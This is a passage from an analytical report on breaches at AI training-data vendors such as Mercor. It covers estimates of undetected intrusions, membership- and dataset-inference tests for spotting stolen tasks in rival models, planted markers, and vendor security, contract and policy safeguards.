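Suppose one researcher finds 20 vendor breaches in state registers, and another finds 15 on extortion groups' websites. Ten breaches are on both lists, so the second researcher found half of the first researcher's 20. If the second researcher also found half of all breaches, the total is 30. The lists contain 25 different breaches, so about five are on neither list. The general formula is N = ab/m, where N is the estimated total, a and b are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of breaches on both.

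The method assumes that every breach has the same chance of appearing on a given list, and that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other. Stealthy breaches violate the first assumption. Suppose there were also 40 quiet thefts, and each researcher found two of them, with none in common. The lists would then have 22 and 17 entries, with ten still on both, and the formula would give about 37 breaches when the true total was 70.

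The second assumption fails too, because an extortion group's announcement often prompts the investigation that leads to a state notice. The same breaches then appear on both lists, which makes m larger and the estimate too low. A researcher could use the result as a rough minimum for the number of breaches in which the attackers make themselves known, but it would be almost useless for estimating the number of breaches by spies.

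The method is even less useful for a single company. If two security firms searched Mercor separately and each found the same one intruder, a, b and m would all be 1, and so would N. N would still be 1 if a second intruder, such as a spy, had left months earlier and neither firm could find any trace. It is also unclear whether Mandiant and Latacora searched separately.

### Invented inputs and false precision

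The figure of 26.4 per cent looks like a measurement, but every number behind it is made up. Readers may repeat it without the assumptions, and a precise guess can mislead them more than an admission that nobody knows. The decimals are there only so that readers can check the arithmetic, and are not meant to describe Mercor.

The calculation is still useful because it shows that the assumed rates of intrusion affect the result much more than q or r does. With q at 0.6 and r at 0.3, as in the first example of silence, raising r to 0.9 lowers the chance from 23 to 14 per cent. With r kept at 0.3, raising q from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers it from 26 to 21 per cent. With the original q and r, if weak vendors had a 10 per cent chance of each intrusion and strong ones 1 per cent, the result would be about 8 per cent. If those rates were 60 and 10 per cent, it would be about 48 per cent.

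The largest unknown is therefore how often quiet thieves break into data vendors. Thorough investigations at several vendors, including some that have never reported a breach, would help far more in estimating this than a statement from Mercor about one week in March. A client that hears everything its vendor finds already has a high r, so it would learn most by asking how long the vendor kept its logs and which systems investigators searched.

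A wide range can also be enough for a decision. Suppose a client could replace its exposed tasks for $300,000, and would otherwise lose $5 million if a second intruder had taken them. Replacing them is worthwhile if the chance of that theft is above 6 per cent, and the whole range of 8 to 48 per cent is above that threshold. But if only one undetected intruder in four would take those tasks, the range becomes 2 to 12 per cent, which includes values below the threshold. The client then needs to know what was on the vendor's systems before it can decide.

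### What an observer may write

Mercor has reported one intrusion, between 24 and 30 March 2026, and has not said publicly whether it was the only one. Both statements are based on Mercor's own documents. It would go too far to say that Mercor's investigators found no other intruder, because Mercor has not published such a finding.

An observer could also fairly write that "the reported breach makes another theft at Mercor somewhat more likely, though no public evidence points to one." This gives the direction of the change without specifying its size. An observer would not be justified in writing that a more sophisticated thief "probably" has the files as well. Even with the illustrative inputs, none of which came from Mercor, the chance stayed below half in most cases.

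A numerical estimate has to include its assumptions, as in "If weak vendors have a 30 per cent yearly chance of a quiet theft and strong ones 5 per cent, a reported breach raises the chance of a second intruder from about 18 to 26 per cent." Nobody has the evidence to say "There is a 26 per cent chance that someone else stole data from Mercor," even though the arithmetic is the same.

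## Testing whether stolen data trained another model

If a rival secretly trains a model on stolen tasks, outsiders may be able to find evidence only in the model itself, once the rival releases it. Researchers have developed several tests of whether a developer trained a model on a particular text or dataset. Every test requires a copy of the data, so in practice the vendor or its client has to run it, and a journalist or policy analyst has to judge the reported result. The experiments described here used mostly public text, such as encyclopedia articles, news and maths problems, and none used a data vendor's material.

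### Membership inference on single items

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training on a text raises the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. The tester scores the text using these probabilities and concludes that the developer trained on it if the score is above a chosen threshold.

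But ordinary sentences also score well. Almost any model would assign a high probability to "The tenant shall pay rent on the first day of each month", whether or not it was trained on that lease. Some tests correct for this by comparing the score with another model's. Others use only the least probable tokens, which are harder to predict without training on the text.

Researchers usually report a test's accuracy as its AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues ran five tests on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code, on models of up to 12 billion parameters.

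They suggest two reasons. Developers train on an enormous amount of web text and go through it only about once, so a single page has little effect on the model. Unseen text also overlaps heavily with training text. On average, 32.5 per cent of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared somewhere in the training data.

Some earlier tests seemed to work because of how researchers chose the texts. The popular benchmark WikiMIA used Wikipedia articles from before 2023 as training texts and later articles as unseen ones. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, replaced the older articles with other older articles that the language model Pythia had never trained on. A leading test still picked them out as training texts, with an AUC of 0.7, so it was detecting the articles' age.

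Better tests have helped only a little with web text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) scaled up one of the strongest known tests, which requires training many comparison models. The test worked better than chance on models of up to a billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

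### Fine-tuning data and models behind an interface

Vendor data used for fine-tuning should be easier to detect than web text, because the datasets are much smaller and developers often train on them several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) examines the positions where a model's top prediction for the next token is wrong. If fine-tuning has still made the correct token more probable there, the model was probably trained on the text.

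Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, on news articles. The test found 82.6 per cent of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of unseen ones. It found only 1.5 per cent when they used LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it trains only a small set of added weights. For the larger Llama-2, the test found 99.0 per cent without LoRA and 17.6 per cent with it. A rival that used LoRA could therefore hide most of the evidence, even unintentionally.

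The test needs token probabilities from the suspect model and from the version before fine-tuning. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a tester can get these by downloading an open model or using an online service that returns them. An openly released model such as Alibaba's Qwen is therefore easier to test than a commercial chatbot that returns only text.

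Text-only tests estimate the missing probabilities. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) presents one such test, and *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) later improved on its results. For each word in a text, Niu and colleagues give the model the text before it, ask for the next word several times and count how often the answer is the real word or a similar one.

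On GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku, the test correctly identified an average of 42 per cent of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the others. The sample had only 120 texts of each kind and came from a successor to WikiMIA, so differences in age between the two kinds may have inflated the result. Such tests may also work less well on newer models. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was harder to test than earlier OpenAI models.

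Even if these rates are accurate, a positive result would be weak evidence that a rival used a particular task. Suppose a rival used 20 of a vendor's 1,000 stolen tasks. The test would correctly flag about 8 of those 20 and wrongly flag about 49 of the other 980.

### Dataset inference on whole collections

A test that is barely better than guessing on a single task can still give convincing evidence when applied to a thousand. Suppose a vendor pairs each of 1,000 stolen tasks with a similar task that nobody outside has seen, and checks which of the two a rival's model assigns a higher probability. If the rival never used the stolen tasks and the two groups are otherwise alike, the stolen task should get the higher probability in about 500 pairs. The chance of this happening in 550 or more pairs would be less than 1 in 1,000.

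Dataset inference builds on this idea. In the version by Maini and colleagues, the owner provides a suspect set and a held-out set from the same source, and the tester splits each into two parts. The tester calculates 52 membership scores for every text in the first parts and fits a simple model to learn which scores best separate the two sets. The tester then applies that model to the second parts and checks whether its average outputs for the suspect and held-out texts differ by more than chance would explain. Using fresh texts for the final check keeps the tester from mistaking a coincidence in the first parts for evidence.

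They tried this on Pythia with all 20 sections of its training data. With 1,000 texts from each set, the test correctly detected training on every section at a p-value below 0.1, and more than half needed only about 100 texts. It raised no false alarm when the model had trained on neither set. A threshold of 0.1 allows one false alarm in ten tests of innocent developers, which is too many for an accusation of theft, but many of the p-values were far smaller. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that membership tests work on language models only when testers combine many documents.

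The original method needs the model's probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a version that doesn't need them, but it can fail if the developer used fewer than half the samples. It might miss a rival that kept only the hardest third of a stolen collection.

A vendor may also struggle to supply the held-out set. If the intruder copied the whole project, no unseen tasks remain. Tasks that contractors wrote after the breach differ in date from the stolen ones, which is the same problem that spoiled WikiMIA. Rejected tasks are worse than delivered ones, so a model might assign higher probability to the delivered tasks because they are better written, even if it was trained on neither. The vendor would have to set aside finished tasks at random before any theft and store them where the intruder couldn't reach them.

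Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, doubt that even carefully chosen held-out data is enough to prove that a model was trained on a text. They argue that a tester can't know the risk of a false accusation without knowing how the same model would behave if it hadn't been trained on the data, and no outsider can retrain it to find out. Publishing a text can also influence other texts in the training data. They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because so many other pages mention him.

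This second objection matters less for vendor data, because people don't write about a private lease task online. It would matter more if the vendor had sold the task to several developers whose models then produced text about it.

### Planted markers

The risk of a false accusation is much easier to calculate if the owner plants something random in the data beforehand. Suppose a vendor adds a random four-digit file number to a mock lease. If the lease had no influence on a rival's model, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the real number is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. More generally, Zhang and colleagues prove that, for such a model, the real marker has at most a k/N chance of ranking in the top k of N possible markers.

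A vendor that can see only a model's text output could instead plant invented facts in the training data. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes statements such as "Heritage Pie is from Argentina". These look like ordinary information to a filter, and a model trained on them can later repeat them when asked.

For example, the vendor invents 12 property companies and gives each a head office in a town drawn at random from a list of 20. It has contractors mention each company and its town in 50 tasks, because a model may not learn the pairing from a single mention. It also gives a lawyer a sealed list of the answers, so nobody can later accuse it of choosing the answers to fit the result. After the rival releases a model, the vendor asks the model to choose each company's town from the 20.

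The vendor drew the towns at random, so a model that was never exposed to the records has a 1 in 20 chance on each question, even if it always answers "Leeds". It should get about 0.6 of the 12 right on average. Its chance of getting at least four right is about 1 in 450, and its chance of getting at least five right is about 1 in 5,400. If the vendor tests 30 such models, the chance that at least one gets four or more right could be as high as 6.7 per cent. With a threshold of five, it is at most about 0.6 per cent. The vendor should choose the threshold before it asks the questions.

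Five matches would be strong evidence that information from the records had reached the model by some route. Zero matches would prove little, since the rival might have skipped those tasks or trained on them without its model memorizing the towns. The client would also have to agree to the test, because its own model would be trained on records about 12 fictional companies.

A watermark spreads the marker through ordinary text. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) describes making small edits to a text so that randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often, without changing the meaning. A model fine-tuned on the edited text tends to use those pairs together too. The researchers detected this pattern from generated text alone, with p-values below 0.01, even when watermarked data made up less than 5 per cent of the fine-tuning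 tokens. A vendor could add such a watermark without inventing any facts.

### Why vendor data is harder to trace than web text

Most of these tests look for text that a model has learned to predict, but much of what vendors sell is used to train models without giving them text to imitate. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model learns from its own answers and may never see the rubric used to grade them. The table shows how a rival would use each kind of training material. The last column is partly a matter of judgement.

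| Material | How a rival would use it | What a test could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | The model learns to imitate the answers | Unusually probable answers, or planted markers |
| Preference rankings | Training favours the preferred answers | A larger gap between preferred and rejected answers than before training |
| Rubrics | A separate grader reads them | Odd habits that the rubric rewards |
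| RL environments | The model practises on the tasks | Better results on stolen tasks than on held-out ones, or repeated prompts |
| Project instructions | Staff read them and write new tasks | Probably nothing in the model |

An experiment in *From Representation to Readout* (2026) illustrates the problem. The researchers trained a Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 640 maths problems, including 64 known ones, and held back another 64. After training, the model solved 17.0 per cent of the known problems and 8.8 per cent of the held-back ones. The gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points, but with so few problems the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 15.9. Tests based on the probability the model assigned to the text had little signal to detect.

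Tests designed for reinforcement learning do better. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares a model with its version from before reinforcement learning. The test measures how much more often the model now solves a problem and how much its answers have changed. On Qwen models trained with competition maths, it had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.84, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for older tests.

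The result depended heavily on whether the model still had something to learn from a problem. On problems it had already mastered, the AUC was only 0.49 to 0.55. Liu and colleagues also trained for up to 60 passes over the problems, so a rival that used each problem only a few times would probably leave a weaker trace. Their test needs the weights of both versions of the model, and companies that sell access to a closed model don't publish those weights.

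Other recent tests have similar limits. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing methods performed close to chance and that a new one, Self-Critique, did considerably better. The test in *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) relies on changes in the model's internal layers, which a user of a closed model can't inspect. The test in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) retrains a copy of the suspect model to reproduce the disputed text, so it also needs the weights.

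A model can still repeat data used in its reinforcement learning. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave an open model only the opening markers of a conversation and let it continue. It repeated some of its reinforcement learning problems word for word. This surprised them because the training does not explicitly reward a model for repeating the problems. Their method does not work directly on closed models, whose owners control the opening markers.

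Training records can also leak through on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own attempts and learns from another model's assessment of them. *Leaky Students* (2026) reports that some of this leakage remains even when the tester sees only text.

A rival that expects such tests can rewrite the stolen tasks before training. When Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in training texts, the tests often scored the altered texts as more likely to be unseen than texts the model had never seen. Renaming the 12 property companies would remove the invented facts, and a thorough paraphrase would probably weaken a watermark. The rival may also rewrite the tasks for ordinary reasons, such as adjusting their difficulty or fitting them to its own format.

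A model may also fail to memorize markers placed inside RL environments, because developers usually train it on its own words and actions, not on the documents it reads. In the lease example, the model may learn to look up the head office in the mock files without remembering the town.

A vendor could in principle mark a rubric by tossing a coin to decide which of two arbitrary habits to reward, such as mentioning the amendment before the clause or after it. If the vendor made 20 such choices, a rival's model would have about a 1 in a million chance of matching them all by coincidence. But the client would be paying to train 20 pointless habits into its own model, and none of the experiments described here tested this method.

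### Proof of use and proof of theft

Even a perfect test would show only that a rival's model had learned from the material, not how the rival got it. The rival may have bought it lawfully, bought it from a contractor who sold the same work twice, or obtained it indirectly through another model that had learned from it first.

The vendor's sales records are the first place to check for a lawful purchase. Markers can also help if the vendor varies them between copies. Suppose it gives the 12 property companies one set of towns in client A's copy, another in client B's, and a third in an internal copy that is never sold. If a rival's model reproduces the third set, a normal sale wouldn't explain it. If the model reproduces client A's set, that could mean client A leaked the data. Markers can't provide this evidence if the vendor sells identical copies of an environment to ten developers.

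It is harder to rule out that contractors rebuilt their old tasks for a new client, because near copies can also trigger a test. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often mistake items that closely resemble training data for the training data itself. It warns that an accused developer could use this to discredit an auditor in court. The vendor can check which contractors wrote the flagged items by comparing them with its assignment lists. If they all come from tasks by three lawyers who now work for another vendor, reuse is the likely explanation. If they come from hundreds of contractors who never shared a project, they suggest that someone copied the whole collection.

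The rival may also have obtained the data through the client's own model, by training on its answers. Barbero and colleagues argue that this amounts to training indirectly on the original data, since models repeat parts of their training data. They generated a dataset from one open model and trained a second model on it. On most benchmarks, the second model performed about as well as a model trained on the original data. If the client's model readily names the invented companies' towns, the rival's model could have learned them from its answers. Markers that appear only in the unsold copy are again more useful, because the client's model was never trained on them.

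Dates can rule out a particular breach as the source. If a January 2026 version of the rival's model already shows signs of training on the markers, the March breach at Mercor could not have been the source. If the signs appear only in a later version, the data could have been stolen in March, but it could also have been bought in April.

The strongest evidence of how a rival got the data would come from its own records. Purchase contracts, the original files and their download dates could show whether the data came from a vendor, from a model's answers or from someone selling stolen copies. An employee can disclose such records, or a court can order the company to hand them over, and a successful test could give a judge a reason to do so. Even if the files were stolen, someone would still have to show that the rival knew, since it may have bought them from a broker who claimed to own them.

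## Reducing what a vendor breach can expose

Testing a rival's model for stolen tasks can reveal a theft only after it has happened. A client has more control before it signs with a vendor, when it can still decide what data the vendor will hold, for how long, and who can copy it. Every safeguard costs money or slows the work, and no source discussed here measures how much any of them reduces losses at data vendors. The case for most of them is based on the ways data gets out and a few known breaches.

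### What to send out

Material that a client keeps in-house can't be leaked or stolen from a vendor. The client still needs outside experts, but it often sends them more material than they need.

In the earlier lease example, contractors learned where the client's model was weak because they had to discard the questions it could already answer. The client could instead collect every question, run the model privately and keep only the hard ones. If, for illustration, 40 per cent were too easy, the client would have to buy about 1,667 questions to get 1,000 useful ones. The questions would probably also be of lower quality, because contractors could no longer learn from seeing which ones the model gets wrong.

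A client can withhold some secrets from a vendor without any drawback, such as the names of unreleased products or the skills it plans to buy next. For the rest, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a guide that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) issued with agencies from several other countries, recommends that organisations remove what they don't need and replace sensitive content with synthetic data based on it. This is easy for a lease, where the client can change the names and rents, but a synthetic company mailbox might lose the disorder that made the real one worth buying.

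Keeping work in-house fails if the client's own systems are no safer than the vendor's. Developers have intruders and departing employees too.

### Whose platform to use

If contractors work on the client's platform, an attacker who steals a key from the vendor or gets a tampered library onto its computers should not be able to access the finished tasks. Mercor gave this as the reason its breach had little effect on customers, but nobody has published a comparison of clients that used their own platforms with clients that did not.

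The client has to build the platform and manage accounts for thousands of people it doesn't know, which can delay a project. Someone who steals a contractor's login can still see that contractor's tasks, and a contractor can still photograph the screen.

The arrangement also fails if the vendor's staff have broad access to the client's platform. In the Fireworks case, the storage belonged to Uber, but the thief got in with Fireworks' credentials. Logins that expire within hours and give access to only one project would reduce this risk. The client should also run the project's chat channel; otherwise, contractors will discuss the grading rules on the vendor's Slack.

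### How to split a project

A client can reduce the number of tasks exposed in a single theft by splitting the work, for example by giving its lease questions to one vendor and its tax questions to another. But every vendor needs a copy of the project instructions, so adding vendors makes the instructions more likely to be stolen. If each vendor has a 10 per cent yearly chance of an unnoticed theft and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy of the instructions is stolen in a year rises from 10 per cent with one vendor to 27 per cent with three.

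Splitting the work by component protects the method better. The vendor could write the questions and mock documents while the client's staff write the rubrics. Someone who stole the vendor's files would then have the tasks but would need to write new rubrics to score the answers. The drawback is lower-quality rubrics, since the lawyer who wrote a question usually knows best what a good answer needs.

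A vendor can limit what a dishonest contractor or a stolen contractor login exposes by showing contractors only their own tasks. This does not limit what someone can reach with an engineer's key to the whole data store. It also fails when contractors share what they see with each other or work for several of the client's vendors.

### How long to keep projects

Suppose two vendors each deliver 1,000 tasks a month. One deletes each task 24 months after delivery, and the other after 90 days. An intruder who copies everything on a single day gets 24,000 tasks from the first vendor and about 3,000 from the second.

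The benefit is smaller if the vendor is growing or if old tasks lose value. The rates in this table are invented.

| Assumption | Loss at the 90-day vendor as a share of the loss at the 24-month vendor |
|---|---|
| Steady output, and tasks keep their value | 12.5% |
| Output doubles every six months, and tasks keep their value | 31% |
| Steady output, but a task's value halves every six months | 31% |
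| Output doubles and value halves every six months | 50% |

When output doubles every six months, the last three months account for 29 per cent of everything the vendor has ever produced, and the last 24 months for 94 per cent. The last three months therefore account for 31 per cent of the last 24 months' output. Such growth is not extreme, as Mercor's annualised revenue more than quadrupled between March and September 2025. In the last row, deletion removes most of the tasks but only half the value. Deletion does more to protect old project instructions, because they stay useful for longer.

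Short retention helps less against an intruder who stays than against one who copies the data and leaves, because an intruder who stays can also copy new work as it arrives. If one stayed for 393 days, the average in Mandiant's BRICKSTORM cases, a vendor that keeps data for 24 months could lose 1,123 days of work. A vendor that keeps it for 90 days could lose 483 days, or 43 per cent as much.

If the vendor deletes its files early, it can't use them to repair a faulty grader months later, so the client must keep a good copy. A lawsuit may also require the vendor to keep material it would otherwise delete.

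A vendor that promises to delete data within 90 days may still hold it for much longer. If the vendor keeps backups for a year, a deleted task may survive in them until 15 months after it was created. A task from the first week of a year-long project can also last about 15 months if the 90 days begin only when the project closes. Copies in chats and on contractors' laptops may never be deleted.

Mercor lists several changes since its breach, including audits of outside software, regular replacement of keys, tighter network controls and continuing tests by independent researchers. These should make a break-in harder or shorter, but Mercor does not list keeping less data among the changes.

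### Who can export, and what the logs record

Most contractors need to read only one task at a time, and few people need to download thousands. A vendor can show tasks only in a browser, require a second person to approve large exports, and limit how much each account can download in a day. With a limit of 50 GB a day, one account could have taken at most 300 GB in six days, or 7.5 per cent of the 4 TB that Lapsus$ claims to have from Mercor. The limit would also slow an employee who tried to copy data before leaving the company.

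An intruder could get around the limit with 14 stolen accounts, or with a key to the storage system if the limit applies only to the website. Engineers who move large files every day may also tire of waiting for approval and share a public link instead.

Logs should record who opened, searched for or exported each file. The vendor should store them separately, where an intruder on its everyday systems can't delete them. They can reveal a theft in progress, and the client can use them afterwards to identify which tasks to replace, but they don't prevent theft.

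Keeping logs for the usual 90 days is not enough, since at least half of the espionage cases in Mandiant's 2025 figures went unnoticed for longer. One year of logs would cover the median case but not the average BRICKSTORM case, so it is reasonable to ask a vendor whose data might interest spies to keep them for two years.

A vendor should therefore delete tasks early and keep logs for much longer, provided that the logs contain no task text or working keys. Even good logs won't help if nobody acts on them or if the theft looks like normal work, as when Uber's alerts failed to distinguish the two. At little expense, the vendor can also put a fake key in each project folder that raises an alarm when someone tries it, though a careful thief may leave it alone.

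### What the contract should say

A private vendor generally has no legal duty to tell a client about stolen rubrics, so the contract has to create one. The deadline for that notice also matters. Fireworks warned Uber three days after discovering its breach and two days after the intruder reached Uber's data, which would have roughly met a 72-hour deadline. With a 24-hour deadline, Uber might have cancelled the stolen credentials before the thief used them, or at least sooner. The deadline should run from when the vendor first suspects a breach, because confirming one can take weeks.

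A clause on forensic access should give the client the findings about its own data and let an outside expert examine the relevant logs. It should also require the investigators to report every intruder they find and the systems and dates they searched. If the vendor objects that the logs contain other clients' secrets, an expert bound to secrecy can read them and report only what concerns the client.

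The deletion clause should cover backups, chats and the vendor's own suppliers. A client can rarely verify deletion from outside. It can ask the vendor to try to retrieve 20 old tasks, but a failed search doesn't prove that no copy exists. A stronger method is to encrypt each project with a separate key that the client controls. Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups. This doesn't protect tasks while contractors are using them, or copies that someone has already decrypted.

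These terms can raise the price and exclude good small vendors. A firm of 20 people may also promise to report a breach within 24 hours but have no one on duty at night to detect an intruder. A vendor can't report a theft it never detects, and damages paid later won't make the stolen method secret again.

### Keeping fewer contractor records

A vendor needs to verify a contractor's identity, but it doesn't need to keep the passport scan. An outside service can check the document and send back only the result, the date and a reference number. To detect when two accounts use the same passport, the vendor can also store a code computed from the passport number and a secret key. If the code were computed from the number alone, a thief could try every possible number until one produced it.

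This protects contractors only if the checking service also deletes the passport scan. Otherwise the service holds scans from many companies' contractors, and a single theft can expose them all.

Shorter retention works better for passport scans than for tasks, because a passport stays useful to a thief for years. Mercor hired about 2,500 contractors a month in 2025. A vendor hiring steadily at that rate would hold 60,000 scans if it kept each one for 24 months, 7,500 if it kept them for 90 days and about 250 if it kept them for three days. The vendor has to keep tax and payment records longer, but it can store them in a separate system that project staff can't open.

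Interview recordings are harder for a vendor to do without because comparing them can reveal fraud. A vendor that deleted each video immediately might miss a match like the one between two Mercor candidates whose interviews showed the same room. It could keep recordings for a few weeks of fraud checks and then store only the interviewer's notes. A breach would then expose fewer faces and voices, but the vendor would find it harder to recognise fraud that unfolds over a longer period.

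A vendor can set its monitoring program to record only the window that contains its task, which would keep most of a contractor's other work out of the pictures. It can also delete the pictures sooner. If the vendor in the earlier example deleted them after two weeks, it would hold 240 pictures of the bank programmer's screen at a time instead of 6,000, and only one or two would show anything from the bank. The vendor would then have less evidence if a dispute over pay or cheating arose after the pictures were deleted.

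### What a security certificate shows

Vendors often answer questions about security with a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on the vendor's safeguards. A Type 1 report covers how well the safeguards were designed as of one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the safeguards worked over a period, usually several months. For example, the auditor might sample 25 former workers and find that the vendor closed all their accounts within a day.

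That finding would be useful, but it wouldn't rule out an intrusion or show that the vendor had good reason to keep passports. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends asking which systems the report covers, when the auditor tested them, what has changed since and how independent the auditor was. A year-old report on a fast-growing vendor may describe a much smaller company. Journalists have less to examine because companies usually share the full report only under a confidentiality agreement.

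For its own certifications, LiteLLM had used Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining such reports. In March 2026, days before the attack on LiteLLM, the anonymous writer deepdelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company faked compliance by inventing evidence, writing conclusions that audit firms simply approved, and skipping major requirements. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers then announced they were moving to rival platforms.

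Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the allegations point by point. The company said that independent, licensed auditors tested the safeguards and issued the final reports. It attributed the similar wording in the reports to standard frameworks and said that its pre-written policies and board minutes were only templates. But Delve also described giving customers a draft report to edit before the auditors tested anything. A client would want to know what the auditors changed afterwards, though that order of events doesn't prove fraud.

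Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, later apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, and said that the company was removing auditing firms that did not meet its standards, had stopped all automation that interacted with audits, and was offering free re-audits. This seems inconsistent with Delve's earlier description of its auditors as established, independent firms. Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen company data and mixed invented claims with material taken out of context. If this is true, data was stolen from a company that holds information about its customers' security.

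The start-up investor Y Combinator has since asked Delve to leave its programme. Hills reports that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, cited a breakdown of trust, and describes the allegations as still contested. None of the accounts discussed here mentions a court or regulatory ruling on the allegations.

A vendor may have working safeguards even if its certificate is in doubt. Scape, a Delve customer, said in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* that its safeguards existed independently of Delve and that the question was whether Delve had properly verified them. A client in doubt can ask its vendor to demonstrate a few safeguards directly, for example by closing an account or finding a test intrusion in the logs.

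No public evidence connects the allegations to the LiteLLM attack. A rigorous auditor might have questioned LiteLLM's unpinned copy of Trivy and its long-lived credentials, but even a sound audit could have missed them. A client that checked Mercor's certificates would probably have learned nothing about LiteLLM, which was one of many libraries on Mercor's systems.

### Official guidance

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, makes ten recommendations. Several would limit what a theft exposes, such as sorting data by sensitivity, restricting access, encrypting it and masking personal details. However, the guidance is mainly about tampering. Its advice on deletion covers wiping a drive before reuse or disposal, but not how long a vendor should keep a project's data.

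Protecting data against tampering can increase what a thief finds. The NSA recommends saving each lasting change to a dataset as a new entry and, where feasible, using a database that never overwrites old entries. A vendor following this advice would keep every draft of a rubric unless it also set a deletion date. The guidance does allow deleting material that is no longer relevant.

NCSC-NZ gives more advice about suppliers in its March 2026 guide. It advises organisations to examine how vendors handle data, put security duties in contracts and make sure suppliers report incidents "upon discovery". Requiring reports upon discovery is a better starting point than setting a fixed number of days, but a contract still has to define discovery.

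A general guide to supplier risk by Boyens, Smith and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST covers strategies, policies, plans and risk assessments. According to Inside Cybersecurity's summary, the checks begin when a buyer identifies a need and continue after it awards the contract. A data vendor's client could use the same process, since a vendor that handled one small project safely may not be able to do so with ten.

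NIST is also writing guidance specific to AI. Its preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (December 2025), covers the supply chains that AI systems depend on, including data. The National Law Review reports that the draft calls for AI-specific contract terms, continuous monitoring and the inclusion of key suppliers in incident planning. By mid-November 2026, NIST had renamed the project and was still reviewing comments, according to its *Cyber SI Profile* (SI stands for "super intelligence"). A client can borrow from the draft, but it isn't a finished standard.

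### Whether the state should help

Kannegieter proposes that the US government help protect data vendors that matter to the national interest. It could give them intelligence about threats, test their systems and help them respond to attacks. He cites as precedents the NSA's security services for defence contractors and the FBI's Business Alliance Initiative, which gives companies threat information and assesses their exposure to foreign spies.

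His economic argument is that developers may stop paying for good datasets if rivals can get stolen copies for free. The security argument is that a start-up has little chance of stopping a determined intelligence service by itself, and a government may know about an attack before any private company does. A vendor may also spend too little on security because much of the harm from a theft falls on its clients and contractors.

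One argument against free public help is that the companies involved can pay for security themselves. Mercor is worth billions of dollars, and its clients include some of the richest companies in the world. Those clients can buy better monitoring or refuse to use a vendor without it, and free public help could weaken their reason to do so. Theft also has not visibly discouraged investment so far. Mercor reported more work from leading developers in the months after its breach.

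Many known losses also had simple causes. Scale AI, for example, left client documents open to anyone who had the link, which it could have fixed without secret intelligence. Some vendors reportedly also sell to Chinese developers, so the government could spend money protecting tasks from theft while a foreign rival bought the same tasks lawfully. The government could help only vendors that agree to limit those sales, but vendors that depend on them might refuse the help.

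Contractors also have reason to worry about their privacy, because an agency that tested a vendor's systems or investigated a breach might see their passports, interviews and private messages, many of them from people outside the United States. Official support for a few "national-interest" vendors could also put smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

A limited programme would avoid most of these problems. The government could warn vendors of all sizes about tampered software and stolen logins without seeing any contractor's records, and leave vendors and their clients to pay for everyday security. Such a programme would do less against a determined foreign intelligence service, the threat that best justifies state help.
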